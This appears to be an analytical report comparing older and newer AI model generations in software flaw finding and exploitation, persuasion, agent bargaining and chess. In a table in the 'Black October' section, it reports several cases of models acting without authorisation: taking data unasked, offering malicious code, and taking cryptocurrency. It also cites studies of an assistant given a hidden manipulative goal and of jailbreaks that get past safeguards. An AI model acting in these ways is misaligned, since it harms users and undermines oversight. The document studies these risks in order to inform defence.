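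The largest gap in the evidence is that no one has tested neighbouring model generations on a network with each generation attacking and defending against the other. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) shows that attackers and defenders can be paired this way on a large scale. It reports a competition that matched 22 attacking set-ups with 21 defending ones in nearly every combination, for more than 18,000 battles. But the attackers were trying to manipulate AI agents, not break into networks, and the same model ran both sides.

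A crossed test on networks could be much smaller. Running each of the four pairings of Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 100 times would take 400 matches, fewer than CyberArena has already held. No CyberArena entrant spent more than $30.60 a match on average, so at those prices the tokens for both sides would cost less than $25,000. Repeating the test with a 30-minute head start for the defender would double the cost and show whether preparation makes up for being a generation behind.

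## Finding, fixing and exploiting software flaws

CyberArena's results suggest that a newer model helps most when a flaw is new to everyone and both sides start work on it together. The search for flaws in widely used software is a contest of that kind, spread over years and millions of machines. The hospital's records system depends on operating systems, web software and browsers that many other organisations also use. Much of that code is public, so a supplier and a criminal group may well be searching the same files in the same week.

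For any single flaw, the result depends on who finds it first and how fast the fix reaches users. An attacker who finds it first can exploit it until somebody else notices, while a supplier who finds it first still has to write, test and release a fix. A hospital that uses the software can lose this race without running a model itself, because it can't install the update until the supplier releases it.

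### One hundred flaws

Suppose the records system contains 100 undiscovered flaws. An older model finds 60 of them and a newer one finds 80 (the numbers are invented). The supplier has the older model and fixes everything it finds, while the attackers have the newer one.

If the newer model finds everything the older one does, 20 flaws are left for the attackers. If each model finds flaws independently of the other, Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula gives 80 × (100 − 60)/100, or 32. Both figures assume every fix is in place before the attack. If the supplier searches first but the hospital hasn't installed any fixes, the attackers can still use all 80.

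The table gives the number of usable flaws for every pairing. In the last column, the attackers can also read the published fixes, so they know of every flaw that either side has found.

| Pairing | Newer model finds everything the older one does | Finds are independent | As in the first column, but the hospital hasn't installed the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New attacker, old defender | 20 | 32 | 80 |
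| New attacker, new defender | 0 | 16 | 80 |
| Old attacker, old defender | 0 | 24 | 60 |
| Old attacker, new defender | 0 | 12 | 80 |

If attackers need only one flaw to get in, the capability gap decides the contest only in the first column, where removing the gap takes them from 20 flaws to none. When the two sides' finds are independent, the attackers always have at least 12.

In the last column, an attacker with the older model has 60 flaws when the supplier also uses the older model, and 80 when the supplier upgrades. The supplier's better model found 20 flaws that the attacker would have missed, and the published fixes reveal them. A supplier's upgrade can therefore give a weaker attacker more flaws to exploit until users install the fixes. This assumes that the older model can build an attack from a fix, which is a different skill from finding the flaw unaided.

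Researchers could test which column is closest to reality by giving an older and a newer model the same code and comparing the flaws they find. The newer model would miss about 12 of the older model's 60 finds if the two models' finds were independent, and none if it found everything the older one did.

### What Mythos Preview found

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it first to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes about a month of searching, in which the model found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic counted thousands rated high or critical in severity. Outside experts checked 198 of the reports. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating on 89% and came within one level on 98%.

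Many of the flaws were old. The oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in FFmpeg for 16 years, though automated tools have tested that video program with millions of random files. The searches were also inexpensive. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

Anthropic also ran its older models on the same tests, and the size of the gap depended heavily on the skill being tested. In one test, each model made a single run on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. Opus 4.6 caused 150 to 175 crashes at the mildest of five severity levels and about 100 at the next. Mythos Preview caused 595 across those two levels, more than twice as many. Mythos Preview also took complete control of ten programs, while Opus 4.6 never got past the third level.

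The difference was far larger when the models had to turn known flaws in Firefox into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

A defender mainly needs to find flaws and fix them, and Opus 4.6 was already good at that. It had sent Firefox's developers 112 bug reports, all of them genuine. An attacker also needs a working exploit, and Opus 4.6 was nearly useless at writing them. So being one generation behind hurt defenders much less than attackers, at least in early 2026. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain most in the long run but warn that attackers may have the advantage during the transition.

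Defenders gained less from their head start than the number of flaws they found suggests, because fixing them was slow. When Carlini and colleagues wrote, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws that had been found. Anthropic sends the most serious ones to human reviewers first to avoid swamping maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, and this review takes time.

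*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Project Glasswing's partners went on to find more than 10,000 flaws. By its account, the head start was over by late September, because Z.ai, a Chinese developer, had released the open-weight GLM-5.3, which can also build complete exploits by itself. What Toner calls the adaptation buffer had lasted about four months. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

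### Whether it was a leap

Some security experts thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos's cyber capabilities. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the security writer Bruce Schneier even called the announcement a marketing stunt. According to the post, the main dispute is whether older models could largely have done the same thing. If they could, a defender with an older model had little to fear from Mythos, and there was less reason to restrict it.

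In a review of the public evidence for Epoch AI, Chauvin, Barry and colleagues (2026) found a large jump in the ability to build exploits, which put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. Its gain in finding flaws was unclear, because the organisations in Project Glasswing also spent far more on searching than anyone had before.

Differences in spending make the models harder to compare. If the older model has a 60% chance of finding each of the hundred flaws, one pass finds 60. A second, independent pass finds 60% of the remaining 40, bringing the total to 84, more than the newer model finds in one pass. A supplier with twice the budget would then appear to have a better model. But if the older model cannot find the 40 missed flaws at all, a second pass finds no more. Xint's test on V8, where an older model failed with about 80 times the spending, shows that this can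 happen too.

Anthropic's crash test avoids part of the problem because every model got one run per entry point. However, it is the developer's own test, and the models may have used different numbers of tokens per run.

Critics also point to other ways of finding the same flaws. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), researchers can already find many of them without Mythos, which is often more expensive and harder to get. The security firm Aisle claimed its own agents beat Mythos on several tests. Axios also reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber scored higher on key benchmarks than Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. If so, Anthropic's clear lead lasted less than three months.

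A developer's overall rank can be a poor guide to how well its models find and exploit software flaws. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* describes an internal test in which models had to rediscover and exploit known flaws, including one that allowed account takeovers at a large American bank. GLM 5.1, which some people suspect Z.ai of training on Opus 4.6's outputs, did better than Opus 4.6.

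Tests on known flaws have two weaknesses as evidence that a model can discover new ones. Carlini and colleagues note that a model may remember a published flaw from its training. A tester who already knows where the flaw is can also shorten the search considerably, by accident or to save money. The run that found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but it was one of a thousand runs in a $20,000 search, and nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. An older model that spots the flaw when given the right file has therefore not shown that it could do the whole search.

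Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours made an early explainer video about the danger. In his later *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he gives a 50/50 chance that the coverage had overstated the danger.

The exploit results are strong evidence of a real capability gap, because the same developer ran the same experiment on both models and Mythos Preview succeeded about 90 times as often as Opus 4.6. But Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend, so its lead was larger than an ordinary generation's. The next release, Mythos 5, looked much more routine, and Epoch AI describes it as only a modest improvement on cyber benchmarks. A hospital whose defences are one ordinary release behind shouldn't expect to face a gap as large as the one between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview every few months.

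### What older models find

AISI's engineers spent two weeks using several frontier models defensively, to look for mistakes in a copy of the cloud platform on which AISI does its research. They assumed that an attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted other people's data. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that every model found something worth fixing, and concludes that a scan with any recent model is likely to be useful.

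That supports the view that a defender's position matters more than its model. But the most serious problem took a chain of five independent steps to exploit. It gave an ordinary user access to other people's work and data, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model with strong cyber skills found the chain for under £150 in tokens. The most capable models were the ones that combined several flaws in this way, so an older model might have fixed many other problems but left that chain open. AISI didn't publish how many problems each model found, so it's unclear how much the models' findings overlapped.

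The tokens for the whole project cost less than £1,000, and people's time cost more. Asking a model to review the source code was the easiest method to set up and produced the most reports marked high or critical. Many of the reported flaws turned out to be less serious than the model had suggested, or impossible to exploit, and only AISI's most experienced engineers could tell which. The hospital probably has few such people, so a newer model that raised fewer false alarms might help it more than one that found more flaws.

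Another case, in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, gives some idea of how much different teams' finds overlap. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* says that the security firm Calif found a critical flaw in PHP with GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Wiz, another security company, independently found the same flaw and a second one. Both flaws were about ten years old. New tools had probably made the same flaws findable for everyone who had them, since it would otherwise be quite a coincidence for two teams to find the same flaw at about the same time after so many years in which nobody reported it.

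The second search covered the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a single run that found 948 flaws that let someone with an ordinary account take full control of a machine. The run also produced a patch for each flaw. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, reports that the model was unreleased, that its agents built a working exploit for every flaw, and that the cost was about $1,280 per flaw.

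Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues*, reports that people were already publicly discussing a third of the flaws the model found. If OpenAI's search had been independent of everyone else's, that would mean the rest of the world had found about a third of all such flaws. If both searches found the easier flaws first, the true share is lower. The unreleased model still found more than 600 kernel flaws that weren't yet under public discussion. These would give an attacker a large advantage, although the attacker would already have to be on the machine to use any of them.

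OpenAI also reports that stronger models find more flaws, which agrees with the invented figures of 60 and 80. Its results don't show whether the stronger model also finds every flaw the weaker one finds.

### When the fix gives the flaw away

Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so a security fix appears in the source code before users get the version that contains it. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), Mozilla describes these fixes as ordinary improvements, so an attacker first has to work out which changes fix security flaws, a task that used to take an expert.

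*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test that Epoch AI ran in late October 2026 to see whether GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, could do this. Epoch AI gave the model a Firefox release, simple tools and the information public on the day of that release. It told the model to look for fixes that hadn't reached users yet and let it work alone for up to 48 hours. To succeed, the model had to build a web page that, as soon as someone opened it, read a file from their computer and sent it to the attacker.

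GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places the same model at least half a year, or several generations, behind the frontier.

The attacks worked even on people who had installed every Firefox update, because no release yet contained the fix. Users, including hospital staff, could do little to protect themselves, so Mozilla had to release the fix faster.

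How much would a newer model have added? If a fix is public for r days before users have it and the attacker needs x days to build the exploit, the attack works for

w = r − x

days. With r at 7 and x at 2, the limit Epoch set, the attacker has five days. A model twice as fast would have six. The newer model changes who wins only if users get the fix between one and two days after it becomes public, when the older model is too slow and the newer one isn't. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, and a fix may wait longer than that before it goes into one.

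An attacker can also choose which fix to work on. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches, or 44%. Anthropic's publicly available models, with their safeguards off, built some too, but fewer. Suppose an older model succeeds half as often, 22% of the time, and ten usable fixes are public at once. If the attempts are independent and each model tries all ten, the older model has a 92% chance of building at least one working exploit, and Mythos Preview has a chance of over 99%. The gap between them shrinks from 22 percentage points on a single fix to about 8 across ten.

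The $1,000 excludes much of what Epoch spent on the Firefox work, which came to over $100,000 including early tests and a realistic offline copy of the environment. A real attacker could avoid some of that spending, but not all. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 more. Ament and colleagues are not very reassured by this failure, since better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. They suggested that Kimi K3.1 Pro might be such a model, and its developer, Moonshot, published the weights a few days later.

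Published fixes weren't enough on their own, either, because every attack on the most recent versions also needed the same unpublished flaw. Epoch reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. That should make later attacks of this kind harder, since fixing one flaw can break a whole set of attacks. But a lagging model was able to use this flaw even though Mozilla had already received many reports from better models. That counts against the first column of the table, where a supplier with the newer model leaves an attacker with an older one nothing to exploit.

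Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to release them, and move fixes from test versions to the public release faster. Keeping source code secret protects software less than it used to. Mythos Preview built full attacks from 8 of 21 patches to the Windows kernel, whose source code isn't public. Nobody at Epoch has tried building attacks from patches with an open-weight model.

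### Black October

A run of alarming disclosures in October 2026 led people on online forums to call the month "Black October", according to The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026). One popular thread grouped new flaws in PHP, GitLab and Node.js, all widely used to build websites and software, with break-ins at hosting companies and trouble with digital certificates. These events had little in common. Attackers had tampered with the update servers of AOMEI Backupper, a backup program, between April and July, and the article's account of that case mentions no AI. The article also warns that disclosing a flaw is not the same as an attack.

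Lake (2026), in *The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane*, covers several cases known to have involved a particular AI model. The table adds OpenAI's account of who found the PHP flaws.

| Case | Model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in PHP | GPT-5.6 Sol, in Calif's search | Fixes came out on 21 October; the US government listed the flaws as exploited on 26 October |
| Vote totals from the state of Georgia | An internal Claude model on a statistics project | It took public totals without being asked, but no voter records |
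| Malicious code offered to an open-source project | Claude Mythos 5, in an AISI test in July | The project's maintainers refused it |
| Cryptocurrency from somebody else's wallet | An OpenAI research agent | The tokens were on a test network and had little value |

In the last three cases, a model did something nobody had authorised. These cases matter for AI safety, but none involved an opponent with an older or newer model. Lake also reports that a hacker used ARTEX, an AI system for penetration testing, in attacks from late September to early October. ARTEX is not itself a model, so the generation the hacker was using can't be identified from its name.

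The PHP case comes closest to a race between finders and fixers, and defenders started well. OpenAI, Calif, Wiz, PHP's maintainers and the internet company Cloudflare spent about two months on the response and prepared protections before announcing anything. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes the five-stage plan that OpenAI drew from this experience, in which the maintainers of the affected software decide who learns of a flaw first. Limiting who knows about a flaw delays attackers, but it leaves most users unprepared until the announcement.

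In response to the announcement on 21 October, website operators around the world, including government agencies and media organisations, took services offline. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) stresses that the shutdowns were a precaution and don't show that anyone had hacked the sites. On the day of the announcement, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said it had seen no exploitation. Five days later it added the flaws to its list of vulnerabilities under active attack and gave civilian federal agencies until 29 October to fix them.

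That deadline came eight days after the fix. Epoch had given GLM 5.3 two days to build an attack on Firefox. PHP is a different target, but the comparison suggests that even an emergency deadline now gives an attacker who is several generations behind time to build an attack.

CISA's listing means that somebody used the flaws, but it doesn't show whether the attackers used AI or how many victims there were. It is also unclear whether anyone found the flaws before Calif and Wiz and kept quiet about them, which would matter most to someone who had been running PHP for ten years. The finders didn't need the newest model. Calif probably found its flaw before GPT-6 Astra came out, and GPT-5.6 Sol was a generation old by the time the fixes appeared.

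Attackers sometimes find flaws before defenders do. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that Google confirmed "with high confidence" that attackers had used an AI model to discover and exploit an unknown flaw and bypass two-factor login. The newsletter calls this the first documented case. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

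The people who install fixes now have far more to do. Microsoft publishes its security advisories once a month, and until June 2026 it published about 100 each time. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026) counts 975 in September and 1,415 in October. Microsoft delivers many fixes in a single update, so a hospital doesn't have to test 1,415 of them separately, but someone still has to decide which updates can't wait. Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told *Fortune* that AI has made old flaws cheaper to find and exploit while defence hasn't sped up. He thinks this could be temporary if AI becomes able to install urgent fixes without interrupting a website's normal work.

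The title of Dontje's post suggests a more hopeful possibility, that the flood will end when the old flaws run out. If it does, the monthly count should fall even while companies keep searching as hard as they do now. But Microsoft's figures would look the same if the count fell because suppliers had stopped looking or maintainers had stopped keeping up with the reports, and the hospital would then be no safer.

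## Persuasion and bargaining

An attacker who can't find a flaw in the hospital's software can still try to persuade a staff member to let them in. People stay much the same while AI models improve, so most persuasion experiments resemble static tests of hacking. Researchers have several models argue the same position to similar people and compare how much each one changes their views. The topic is usually political, and researchers usually measure the change in percentage points on a 0-to-100 agreement scale.

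### Size, training and instructions

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 25,982 American adults, run in spring 2024 to test whether larger models write more persuasive messages. Some participants read a message of 150 to 250 words by one of 24 models, some read one by the researchers, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated one of ten policies. A message from a model of average size moved readers by 5.8 points.

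Larger models were more persuasive, but the gains shrank quickly. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest models in the test, weren't significantly more persuasive than a seven-billion-parameter open-weight model that is probably less than a fortieth of their size. The best-fitting curve implies that a model ten times larger still would add less than one point.

Much of the larger models' advantage may have come from more reliably writing messages that were readable, on topic and on the assigned side. When Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for messages' scores on these criteria, the link between model size and persuasion weakened. The strongest models already had full marks, so an even larger model could not improve this way. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

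A conversation gives a better model more opportunity to persuade than a single message does. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Talking with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than reading a message it had written. The team also separated the effect of model size from the effects of training and instructions.

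| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, open-weight models | 2.3 |
| The same technique, commercial models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personal details about the listener | 0.4 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |

The researchers trained a second model on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would change the listener's mind most. Choosing replies this way raised a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, which matched the August version of GPT-4o.

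The last row is closest to a one-generation gap. The two versions of GPT-4o are nearly eight months apart and apparently the same size, so the gain probably came from OpenAI's further training. Bigger models weren't reliably more persuasive. The March GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which probably used several times as much computing power, moved them by 10.5 and 9.1.

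Someone with the older GPT-4o could close most of the 3.5-point gap by telling it to use facts and picking its best replies, if the two gains add together, but only against an opponent who does neither. The newer version also gained more than the older one from being told to use facts.

### Newer models from the same developers

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people, run in August and November 2025. The experiments used leading models from four developers, with Grok 4 as xAI's model both times. The chatbots argued about immigrants' college tuition or the minimum wage. The table shows the minimum-wage results, measured as the increase in the percentage of people who ended up on the chatbot's side.

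| Developer | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4: 15.9 | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 16.7 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 14.1 | Gemini 3: 13.6 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 11.7 | GPT-5: 14.5 |
| xAI | Grok 4: 12.7 | Grok 4: 10.7 |

Grok 4 scored 2 points lower in November than in August although the model hadn't changed, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable. In August the chatbots argued against a higher minimum wage with everybody, and in November they always argued against the person's own opinion. Measured against Grok 4, Anthropic's newer model gained about 3 points, OpenAI's about 5 and Google's about 1.5. The margin of error on each gain is about 5 points, so only OpenAI's is close to distinguishable from zero. In November, Sonnet 4.5 beat Grok 4 by 6 points, so the choice of developer mattered at least as much as an upgrade.

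Instructions could matter more than either. Telling GPT-5 to argue from information cut its persuasive effect across both issues from 20.4 points to 11.0. The same instruction had been the best of eight in the earlier conversation study. GPT-4.1 also did worse with it, while both Claude models did slightly better. A campaign that upgraded its model but kept its old instructions could therefore lose more persuasive effect than it gained.

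Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude, from a comparison with campaign advertising, that recent progress has made models substantially more persuasive. On immigration, the chatbots brought 20 more people in every 100 to their side, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. An experiment with Claude 3.5, several model generations earlier, had found no significant difference between AI and advertising.

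*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment on nine controversial topics that supports the same conclusion. More capable models changed people's minds more often, and weaker ones often left people more attached to their original opinion. This pattern can hold across a wide range of models even if neighbouring releases barely differ.

### Why the gains flatten

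The listener's time is probably the tightest limit on persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested six models against skilled human persuaders, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive model. On average, the models moved opinions by 13.9 points and the debaters by 8.3.

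The researchers then slowed the models to a debater's pace, so that they replied with about 50 words after a minute and a half instead of 294 words in under a second. At this pace, the models only tied with the debaters, who had been coached by then, and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 at full speed.

Persuasion rose with the logarithm of the number of claims. Tripling the number of claims added about 4 points, so another 4 points would take roughly 115 claims. At the same density, those claims would fill nearly 6,000 words and take about 25 minutes to read, but the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A newer model may be able to produce more claims, but few people would keep reading long enough to see them.

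Prior beliefs also limit the effect, because people who mostly agree with a position can't move much further toward it. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who started out fairly unsympathetic to its position, but 3.7 among those who were already fairly sympathetic.

Neither side can keep its arguments to itself, because developers train their models on much of the same public text and anyone who hears a newer model's argument can copy it. Hackenburg and colleagues let the human debaters see what the AI would have said at any point in their own past conversations. The debaters then made 54% more checkable claims but gained only about 1 point, which could be due to chance. They still had to type everything themselves, whereas an older model writes quickly enough to make better use of copied arguments.

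A campaign can also make up for a weaker model by holding more conversations. Based on the figures for the two versions of GPT-4o, it would need a little over a third more conversations with the older version to change opinion by the same amount. The change doesn't last long either way. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

These limits come from short conversations between strangers about politics. A fraudster who spends weeks gaining a nurse's trust has far more time, and a newer model might use that time better. None of these experiments had two models compete for the same listener, as debate and social-deduction games do, so they don't measure how much of a newer model's lead remains after an older one replies.

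### An older model as adviser

An older model might do more good by warning the listener than by arguing back. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) gave 120 people an AI assistant to help with four decisions, such as which candidate to hire or which fund to invest in. In two of the four, the assistant had a hidden goal, such as getting access to all the person's files. Some participants also had an adviser, a second model that read the conversation and sent them private warnings. The assistant ran on Gemini 3 Flash and the adviser on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is one generation older.

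The manipulative assistant got its way 65.4% of the time without the adviser and 30.4% of the time with it. The adviser helped least with hiring, where the 19-point drop could have been due to chance.

Wachowiak and colleagues then ran thousands of simulated conversations in which another model played the person. They drew the manipulator and the adviser from the same family of models and varied the adviser's strength.

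| Adviser | Manipulator got its way |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| Weakest model in the family | 13.5% |
| Middle model | 12.8% |
| Same model as the manipulator | 10.8% |

The weakest advisers gave nearly nine tenths of the protection that a fully matched adviser gave, though most were much less capable than the model they advised against, as when Claude Haiku 4.5 advised against Claude Opus 4.6. Having one of these weak advisers saved 21 decisions in 100, and upgrading to a fully matched one saved fewer than 3 more.

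Spotting manipulation may be easier than carrying it out, or the warnings may work mainly by putting people on their guard. In the simulations, an instruction to be sceptical did nearly as well as the better advisers. *AI Watchdog* (2026) similarly found that warning people at the moment a chatbot tried to manipulate them made them less likely to comply, though they rarely flagged the manipulation themselves.

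The adviser's main drawback is false alarms. When the assistant was honest, people with an adviser made the right choice 8.6 percentage points less often. If wrongly distrusting an honest assistant is as harmful as being manipulated, the adviser does more good than harm only when more than about one conversation in five is manipulative. If being manipulated is ten times as harmful, the threshold falls to about one in forty. The hospital should therefore probably save such an adviser for conversations where a mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for passwords or changes to a supplier's bank details.

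A newer adviser may not raise fewer false alarms. When Wachowiak and colleagues compared small models as advisers, Haiku 4.5 and a tiny open-weight model, Gemma 3 4B, struck the best balance between catching manipulation and not flagging honest advice.

Even perfect fact-checking would leave most of the persuasion in place, because accurate claims persuaded people about as well as false ones, and 81% of the models' claims in the 2025 conversations were accurate. Listeners do need help spotting false claims. In the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether listeners felt their partner had lied. An older model could provide that help, since ratings by a version of GPT-4o agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

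### Haggling over listed prices

When the target is a model, upgrading it can help it resist persuasion. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairings of attacking and target models and found that success in talking a model out of its safeguards fell sharply once the target was the more capable of the two. Bargaining between agents also puts a model on each side, but both sides usually have reason to make a deal, and they compete over the price.

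In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over real products, from electronics to houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the estimated wholesale cost and only the buyer knew its budget. Each model played both roles against every model, including itself. For a closer comparison, the researchers chose DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models as the weak ones, a gap much wider than one generation.

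| Buyer | Seller | Discount from the retail price |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 6.1% |
| Weak | Strong | 3.0 to 5.1% |
| Strong | Weak | 11.3 to 17.4% |

On average, weak sellers took in 9.5% less than strong ones, and weak buyers paid about 2% more. The average deal was worth over $1.4 million, so houses must largely determine both figures. The discounts are probably a better guide to ordinary purchases. All these numbers cover only the 39 deals that every pairing completed.

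The weak seller lost more than the weak buyer because the price had more room to fall than to rise. Two strong agents settled about 6% below the retail price, so a buyer who got no discount would lose only that 6%, while a seller can be pushed down to its costs. If the wholesale cost were 80% of the retail price, a seller that gave a 6.1% discount would keep a margin of about 14% of the retail price, and one that gave 17.4% would keep less than 3%.

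Weak models also made costlier mistakes. As a buyer, the smaller Qwen model exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1. Some buyers told the seller their budget when asked and then paid more than the retail price. A rule outside the model that refuses any price above a fixed limit would prevent both kinds of overspending, whichever model the hospital used.

OpenAI's o3 conceded least as a seller and won the largest discounts as a buyer, but it closed few deals. GPT-4.1 conceded more but made the largest total profit. A newer model that is better at holding out for a good price could therefore leave its owner worse off.

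### A marketplace with two sizes of Claude

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for a week in December 2025. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each agent had $100 to spend. After the interviews, nobody could intervene.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every employee had Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees exchanged goods based on the deals from only one of the all-Opus markets, and they didn't learn which one until the end. That market produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 belong to the same generation, so the experiment measures the effect of a capability gap but not of a newer release.

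For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so the stronger model gave either side an advantage of 12 to 13% of that price. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each, a large difference given that the average person in the real market took part in five to six.

The weaker buyer did much worse here than in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, probably because second-hand goods have no official price to limit what a buyer pays. If the hospital spent $10 million a year through its purchasing agent, overpaying by 2% would cost it $200,000, and overpaying by 12% would cost $1.2 million. The smaller loss seems more likely for gloves from a catalogue, and the larger one for a maintenance contract with no list price.

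Instructions mattered less than in the persuasion experiments. Some employees told their agents to bargain hard and others asked them to be friendly. The aggressive sellers had wanted higher prices to begin with, and once Anthropic adjusted for this, the difference between the two groups could have been due to chance.

People represented by Haiku mostly didn't notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, people rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Anthropic also showed them the results of all four markets and asked them to rank the markets, without revealing which models had represented them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. The sample is too small to show whether there was a real preference, and people may not have minded losing a few dollars to a colleague.

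If the same happened with larger sums, a capability gap could last longer in bargaining than in security. A hospital that loses its patient records to an attacker with a newer model usually finds out and has a reason to upgrade. If its AI purchasing agent overpays, each deal may still look fair, and the hospital could go on using the older model for years. It could detect the problem most clearly by comparing its prices with what other hospitals paid for the same goods.

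## Board games and simulated battles

Games give the cleanest measurements of what a slightly better player gains, because chess programs can replay the same opening thousands of times under the same rules. A hospital that overpays through its AI purchasing agent can't replay the deal with a newer model to see how much the older one cost it.

### Successive versions of chess and Go programs

Stockfish is a free chess program far stronger than any human. Its developers test each version against an earlier one in pairs of games, swapping colours between games. The version with the higher total score wins the pair. The table gives the best results they reported for recent releases.

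| Release | Compared with | Elo gain | Pairs won for each pair lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16 | version 15 | 50 | 12 |
| Stockfish 17 | version 16 | 46 | 4.5 |
| Stockfish 17.1 | version 17 | 20 | nearly 2 |
| Stockfish 18 | version 17 | 46 | 4 |
| Stockfish 19 | version 18 | 44 | more than 3 |

Major steps were about this size years ago too, since Stockfish 11 was 50 points stronger than the version before it.

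By the Elo formula, a 46-point lead gives an expected score of about 57%. This score understates the stronger program's advantage, because most games between programs this strong end in draws, which pull both sides' scores towards 50%. Suppose versions 17 and 18 play 100 pairs of games, every decided pair consists of one win and one draw, and version 18 wins four pairs for each one it loses. To score 57%, it has to win about 35 pairs, lose 9 and tie 56.

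Draws can hide a capability gap almost completely. A player that wins one game in ten and draws the rest has an expected score of 55%, which corresponds to a lead of only 35 rating points. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260131-1146* (2026), a page of test results for Stockfish 18, lists a separate rating for pairs of games, which makes such gaps easier to see. Based on the figures above, version 18's lead would be roughly 95 points if each pair counted as one game.

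How often the newer version wins depends on the length of the contest. Version 18 wins only about 35% of single game pairs, but it would finish ahead in more than 99% of hundred-game matches.

The owner of an old version can also compensate by letting it think for longer. According to its developers, Stockfish 17 analyses games at least six times as fast as Stockfish 14 at about the same quality. Over three major releases, that works out to about 1.8 times the thinking time per release, close to the 1.5 times as many tokens that made up for an ordinary release on AISI's simulated network.

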